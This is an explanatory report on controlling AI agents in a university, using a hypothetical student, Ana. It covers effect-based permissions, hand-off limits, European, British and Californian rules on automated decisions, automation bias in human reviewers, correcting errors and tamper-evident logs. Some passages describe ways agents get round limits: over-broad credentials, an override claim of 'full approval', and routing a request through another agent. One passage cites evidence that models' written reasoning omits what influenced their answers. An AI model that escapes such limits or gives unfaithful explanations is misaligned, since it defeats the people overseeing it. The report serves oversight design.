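Most systems grant an agent permission to use a tool, and two papers from November 2026 explain why that may be too coarse. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The system turns this permission into a general credential for sending mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. The agent can then send the summary to Bob, even though every check worked as designed. At Ana's university, an adviser's approval of one hold could similarly become permission to write to the whole table of holds.

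Wei and Xiong would grant effects instead of tools. An effect might be "place a hold on this student for up to 14 days". The university issues the grant before the agent makes its plan, and software then checks each call:

effects the call could have ⊆ effects the grant allows

The call also has to meet any conditions in the grant, comply with the labels on the data and stay within the shared caps. If the agent changes its plan, the grant stays the same.

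An effect-based design can also compare plans. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent can have only the permissions its plan needs and still have too much access, because a less intrusive plan would have worked. For example, the retention agent might estimate attendance from the Wi-Fi log or ask for the tutor's register. The system should look for a plan that works within the agent's existing permissions before asking anyone to expand them.

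These limits depend on knowing what each tool does. Both papers propose effect contracts, which list the data a tool may read or send and the changes it may make, including changes in other systems. For example, placing a hold might also trigger an email to the sponsor who pays Ana's fees. If the contract omits the email, the hold will pass the check and the sponsor will still get the email. The check may also block useful work if the contract lists effects the tool can't have.

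| | Permission-based | Effect-based |
|---|---|---|
| What the university grants | Use of the hold tool | A 14-day hold on a named student |
| What the software must know | Who is calling which tool | What the call will change and who will learn of it |
| Typical failure | A valid permission covers an action nobody approved | An inaccurate contract hides an effect |
| Maturity | In general use | Mostly proposals and prototypes |

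Wei and Xiong prove several guarantees for their model, including that a hand-off can't increase an agent's authority. Their proofs assume that the contracts are accurate and that every action passes through a check, and they don't measure the complete design in use. The effect-based approach still seems worth the extra work for the few tools that can seriously affect someone, such as those that place holds, cancel appointments, change shifts or send messages. Ordinary permissions, with labels on the sensitive data, can handle most reading.

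### A policy for the retention agent

The controls could come together in a policy like this one for Ana's university.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Identity | The agent has its own account, separate from any adviser's |
| Purpose | Offering help to students who may have stopped attending |
| Data | Weeks without opening seminar pages, whether the student has an approved absence (yes or no), whether she has met her adviser this term, and the adviser's name |
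| Joins | Learning platform with registrar, by student number only, and never with clinic, payroll or Wi-Fi records |
| Actions | Draft an offer of help, or propose a hold of up to 14 days if the student has missed a required advising meeting |
| Barred evidence | Page views may not support a hold |
| Approvals | The adviser sends each message and approves each hold individually |
| Caps | 50 drafts a night, five proposed holds a night and 20 a month, across all sub-agents |
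| Hand-offs | One, with the same or narrower authority |
| Memory | Notes stay in the student's case and keep the labels of their sources |
| Expiry | Credentials end at 6 a.m., notes at the end of term, and the policy after a year |

In mid-November, the agent requests the permitted fields for Ana during its nightly check. The software confirms the agent's identity and purpose, then allows it to join data from the learning platform and the registrar. The combined data show that Ana has opened no seminar pages for five weeks, has no approved absence and has met her adviser this term. The agent drafts a message offering a meeting, one of the night's 50 drafts. In the morning, her adviser reads it, adds a sentence and sends it. Ana can explain her absence if she wants to, and the agent receives no information about the hospital.

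The adviser then asks the agent to find out whether Ana has been ill and to block her registration if she hasn't. The agent tries to join the clinic's calendar with her sick leave, but the software blocks this. Going through the scheduling agent also fails, because the hand-off carries only the retention agent's authority. The agent can't propose a hold either, because Ana has met her adviser and page views aren't allowed as grounds for one. The adviser can't change the policy by adding "I have full approval for this" to the request.

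If the software refuses a request by replying that Ana's clinic record requires consent, it reveals that she has one. It should give the same answer for every student, including those who have never visited the clinic. It could also suggest the permitted alternative of asking Ana.

### What the controls cost

Strict limits can stop an agent from doing useful work. Zhu and Wang tested a system that turns each request into a short-lived certificate, which can narrow an agent's standing permissions but never widen them. Three open-weight models wrote the certificates and planned the tasks. None of 108 harmless trials finished without review, and only 36 produced a draft that a person could approve. In most of the other 72, the model had written a malformed request.

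The controls prevented harm in that experiment. Across 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, the system carried out no unsafe action, though it accepted 40 unsafe drafts. When Zhu and Wang rescored the recorded trials under stricter rules, the number of unsafe drafts accepted fell to zero, but the number of useful ones also fell, from 36 to 15. The models recognised the general kind of request, such as reading or deleting, 73 to 85 per cent of the time, but identified exactly which records it covered only 18 to 58 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better, but a university would be safer having staff set the limits in advance, as in the policy above.

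Approvals also take time. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model, to see where their rules, which classify actions by reversibility, would have interrupted it. In 1,209 harmless runs, the rules would have asked for approval 1,904 times, slightly more than the 1,895 from a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. At the same rate, 300 cases a night would leave advisers about 470 requests each morning.

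Staff who face hundreds of requests may approve them without reading, even if the policy requires individual approval. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related steps into one clearly defined request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. An adviser could approve a message and its follow-up reminder together, but a hold would need a separate decision. Wei and Xiong add that each request should state the consequence and any less intrusive option. No one has tested whether staff would understand such requests better.

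Policies also go out of date. A software update could make the hold tool notify another office without changing the tool's name or the information it asks for, and the old contract would then be wrong. Wei and Xiong's design blocks a tool until someone has signed a contract for its current version. This is safe, but it could stop the retention agent after every update, and staff under pressure to restart it may sign without checking. The university should name a person to maintain each contract and set aside time for the work. If it can't do that for the hold tool, it should limit the agent to drafts.

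## Notice, human review and correction of errors

Even under a policy this strict, an adviser can approve a hold based on a wrong record. Suppose another student with Ana's full name misses a required advising meeting on 12 November. Matching software attaches the missed meeting to Ana's record, the retention agent proposes a hold, and her adviser approves it. Ana finds out when she tries to register and can't. Her rights depend partly on whether the law treats the hold as the adviser's decision or the software's.

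### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

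Losing a term's courses is probably significant enough. The harder question is whether the adviser's approval takes the hold outside Article 22.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a loan to a woman with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant a loan. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation even though it understood the score, and the bank would owe her one but lack the information to give it.

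This reasoning closely fits a risk flag from an outside vendor. If advisers place a hold on nearly every student the vendor flags, the flag itself may count as the decision, and the vendor may have to comply with Article 22. If the university produces the flag itself, it is responsible for both steps, so the gap that worried the Court does not arise. But if an adviser approved the hold based on the flag alone, the decision would still be automated.

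The Court did not say how often staff must follow a score before they draw strongly on it. A high rate of agreement isn't enough to show that they do, because staff should usually follow an accurate score. Suppose advisers approve 98 of 100 proposed holds and correctly reject the other two. If only two holds were wrong, the advisers caught every error, but if 10 were wrong, they let eight through.

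### What explanation Ana can demand

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what explanation people can request. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

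A language model can write a clear explanation of its answer that leaves out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 per cent. Both models are old, but a university still shouldn't treat an agent's explanation of a decision as proof of why the agent made it.

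The university can test the explanation by running the case again with one fact changed. It should run each version several times because an agent may not make the same choice each time. If the agent proposes a hold in 19 of 20 runs with the missed meeting and in none without it, the missed meeting affected the proposal. If the agent read the Wi-Fi log, the university should also repeat the case without the log.

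### Britain's new rules

Britain replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the change turned a general prohibition that had narrow exceptions into a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. The new rules do not apply to earlier decisions. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement".

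The ICO's draft guidance in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) excludes software that only applies a rule set by a human, so the provisions on automated decision-making probably wouldn't cover a hold on every student who owes more than £500. But an agent that assesses whether Ana is losing interest is evaluating her, so its conclusion can be a decision.

A person's involvement in a decision is meaningful only if they consider the relevant data before the decision takes effect and have the authority and training to change it. They must do this for every person affected. Doing spot checks or having designed the system is not enough. The ICO counts a factory worker's pay as an automated decision when an algorithm sets it for each shift, but not a lateness warning that an employee receives after an HR manager has reviewed the clocking-in data.

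Health data have stricter protection. An organisation can base an automated decision on them, even partly, only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law makes the decision necessary and a substantial public interest condition also applies. If the retention agent places an automated hold partly because the Wi-Fi log shows Ana's hospital visits, the university may have broken the law, even if she also missed a meeting.

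When a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says that the explanation has to cover the particular decision, including the factors that contributed to it and whether data from another organisation influenced it, so a general privacy notice is not enough. The organisation normally has a month to deal with a challenge and can extend this by two months in complex cases. Registration could close before then, so the university should lift the hold while it checks.

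These safeguards don't apply if the adviser's review was meaningful, but even a careful adviser could approve the hold based on the same wrong record. Ana would still have her general rights to see and correct her data. The university could give every student the same notice, whoever made the decision. Hers might read: "We blocked your registration because our records show that you missed an advising meeting on 12 November. An AI agent proposed the hold and an adviser approved it. If the record is wrong, reply to this message and we will lift the hold while we check."

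### Which duties apply in December 2026

The British provisions are law, but the guidance on them is unfinished. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May, but its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

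California's regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about matters such as education and work. A human counts as involved only if they can interpret the output and analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They will have to give notice before using it, explain its use on request and often let people opt out. They don't have to offer an opt-out if a qualified person can hear appeals and overturn decisions. Another exception covers tools that allocate work, if the tools function as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate. Ana could therefore learn how a delivery company's software assigned her orders but might not be able to opt out of it. Like the state's rules on reuse, these duties don't cover most universities.

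The EU's AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including tools for managing workers and systems that may determine access to education, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. An agent that blocks registration or assigns library shifts based on workers' behaviour could be covered. An agent that only offers tutoring is less likely to be. The rules for these high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

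| Rules | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | In force |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| ICO guidance on the new UK articles | Draft |
| California's duties on automated decisions | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk education and employment systems | Apply from 2 December 2027 |

From 2027, organisations using these high-risk systems must assign trained people with the authority to oversee them, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them. The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on a high-risk system's output. Unlike Article 22, this right also covers decisions that are not solely automated. But it is of little use to students and employees until their university's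 systems count as high-risk.

### Whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations

All these laws give human judgment some weight, so it matters whether people notice when software is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 40 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

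People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the others.

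Hiring decisions show a similar effect. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates of different races. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose all groups at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90 per cent of the time.

Most of the employers the ICO heard from said that their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence the regulator saw indicated that they were using the tools to make solely automated ones. In one case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score but only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as automated, even though a person clicked the button. A person can therefore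 end up assessing the successful candidates for a job while software rejects the rest.

If advisers read only the cases that a retention agent flags, a student whom it wrongly labels low-risk may never get a review.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people generally can't perform the oversight expected of them. He also argues that the promise of oversight can make a faulty system seem acceptable and let its developers and the agency using it avoid responsibility. He would require agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify its use and show that any proposed human oversight works.

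Evidence from a child welfare service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, suggests that human reviewers can catch some errors. Staff there decide which reports of neglect to investigate, with help from a risk score based on pooled county records. A technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared these with the scores staff should have seen. It found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff also had other information, including what the caller had told them.

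The design of the review matters too. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways of making 199 people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, such as asking them to give their own answer first. These methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing an explanation did, but people liked them least.

The evidence supports Green's doubts about review as institutions usually arrange it, but not the stronger claim that review can never work. The radiologists, doctors and recruiters were all taking part in experiments, and some of these included far more errors than a good system should make. Rare errors could be even harder to catch, because reviewers who almost always see correct proposals have little reason to stay alert. The Allegheny staff did better in a real service, but the wrong scores were not assigned at random, so the study can't establish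 why.

A university can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding invented cases with known mistakes to their queue. If they catch 14 of 20, and 5 per cent of the agent's 400 monthly proposals are wrong, about six wrong proposals will probably get through each month. The university can decide whether that is acceptable when the agent is proposing a reminder or a hold.

Staffing limits how many holds advisers can review properly. If a proper review takes six minutes, an adviser with two free hours a day can do 20. For an agent that proposes 100 holds a day, the university would need five such advisers or a lower cap on holds. Recording how long each review takes would show whether advisers are approving holds in a few seconds.

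### What a reviewer needs to see

An adviser who sees only "missed required meeting, hold recommended" has no reason to doubt it. The adviser can spot the wrong match if the screen also shows that the missed meeting came from a record under a different student number.

The ICO says a person reviewing a challenged decision should have all the relevant data and original facts the system used, along with any new evidence from the person affected. It also recommends an audit trail of the key decision points. If the system considered alternatives, the organisation should understand why the system did not choose them. The same information would help an adviser before a hold takes effect.

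| What the reviewer sees | In Ana's case |
|---|---|
| Sources read | Registrar's meeting list, read at 2 a.m. on 18 November |
| How the records were joined | Name and birth year agree, student numbers differ |
| Purpose claimed | Offering help to students who may have stopped attending |
| Evidence against | Ana's own adviser recorded a meeting with her in October |
| Alternatives | Ask Ana about the missed meeting, or send a reminder |
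| Effect | She can't register for 14 days, and two of her courses are nearly full |

Software should fill in the first three rows from its records of what the agent did. The model can suggest alternatives, but it may invent them after it has chosen the hold. A fixed list of alternatives for each action would be more reliable, and the first option should always be to ask the student.

The reviewer doesn't need to see every record the agent opened. If the agent read Ana's clinic notes by mistake, showing them to the adviser would expose them to another person. The system could instead display a notice that the agent had read restricted data, stop the hold and send the case to someone authorised to investigate.

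### How a correction spreads

Ana replies that she attended her meeting. The registrar finds the false match and moves the missed meeting to the other student's record. The source system is now correct, but copies of the error remain elsewhere.

| Where the error remains | What staff need to do |
|---|---|
| Matching table | Remove the link and mark the two students as different people |
| Data lake | Replace the cleaned and report versions as well as the raw copy |
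| Risk score | Recalculate it from the corrected data |
| Agent memory | Correct or delete the note "Ana misses meetings", and any later notes based on it |
| Other recipients | Tell Ana's sponsor that the email about the hold was wrong |
| Past actions | Lift the hold and restore what she lost because of it |

Staff need to make the corrections in the right order. If they correct the data lake before the matching table, the next nightly run may join the two records again. If they recalculate the score before clearing the agent's memory, the old note may lead the agent to propose another hold. Staff should therefore pause the agent's work on both students until the correction is complete.

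The ICO warns that one inaccurate item in an agent's memory could affect many decisions, and that errors may spread between agents and databases. In its example, a lettings company's agent draws on many sources to assess a tenant. If one source is wrong, the company may struggle to find the error or the conclusions that depend on it. The labels described earlier, which record where each note came from, would let Ana's university search for both.

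To restore what Ana lost, the university might have to find her a place in a course that has since filled up, or in an equivalent one. It should also check every other decision that used the merged record. If the placement agent left her off a list because of her low score, someone has to consider her again.

The correction also affects the other student. She had missed her meeting, but the reminder went to Ana, so she may have gone without help. Ana's adviser may also have seen the other student's details. Simply copying the hold to her record would be unfair, because she never had a chance to respond.

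Under the GDPR, Ana can require the university to correct inaccurate data without undue delay. She can ask it to restrict their use while it checks them. The university must also tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If Ana asks, it must tell her who those recipients are. In the United States, FERPA lets her ask the university to amend an inaccurate or misleading education record and request a hearing if it refuses. FERPA gives her no general right to have the university reconsider decisions based on the record.

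### Logs that help, and the data they hold

To find every decision that used the merged record, staff need to know what the agent read. A usable log contains at least:

- which agent acted, and which person or scheduled job started it
- the purpose of each query, and the version of the policy in force
- the records and fields returned, with the time and version of each source
- requests that the software refused
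- the action taken, who approved it and what they saw
- any later correction

The ICO's call for evidence on AI agents, which closed on 20 November, asked organisations how they log agents' identities and actions in tamper-evident records. It also asked about summaries that show what an agent did and whose data it used (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*).

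One way to make a log tamper-evident is to seal each entry with a hash, a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code:

seal = hash(this entry + previous seal)

If someone later changes an entry in the log, its seal and all the seals after it no longer match. An independent office has to keep a copy of the latest seal, because someone who controls the whole log could otherwise recalculate all the seals. Sealing also can't show that the original entry was true or complete. An entry that accurately records a false match will still have a valid seal.

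When staff correct Ana's record, they shouldn't overwrite the old entry. The log needs to show that the agent saw a missed meeting on 18 November, or nobody could explain the hold. Staff should instead add a linked entry saying that the meeting belonged to someone else, and agents should not be able to use the old entry as a fact about Ana.

A log that copies everything an agent reads soon becomes another pool of records. An agent that checks four fields for 300 students every night would add 438,000 values to it in a year. The log might contain Ana's absences long after the registrar had deleted them. It would also show which advisers worked late and how quickly they approved cases. An institution that kept such a log to check its agents could later search it to discipline students or staff.

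To reduce this risk, the log can record that the agent read version 6 of Ana's meeting record without copying its contents. But if the source system doesn't keep old versions, a reviewer can't see what the agent saw. For consequential actions, the university could keep a sealed copy of only the fields the agent used until the appeal deadline passes. Log entries for routine checks that led to no action need much less detail and can expire sooner.

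The ICO suggests that organisations may need a separate system or agent to monitor their logs. Such an agent could see activity from every department, so it needs its own narrow purpose and should be able to raise alerts but not open cases or change records.

Ana can use the log too. In *Pankki S* (2023), a customer and employee of a Finnish bank asked who had looked at his data. The Court of Justice held that people are entitled to know when and why an organisation consulted their data. They can learn which employees did so only if they need the names to exercise their rights, and the employees' rights must also be taken into account. An agent has no privacy to protect, so the university could tell Ana that the retention agent opened her meeting record at 2 a.m. on 18 November, and why.
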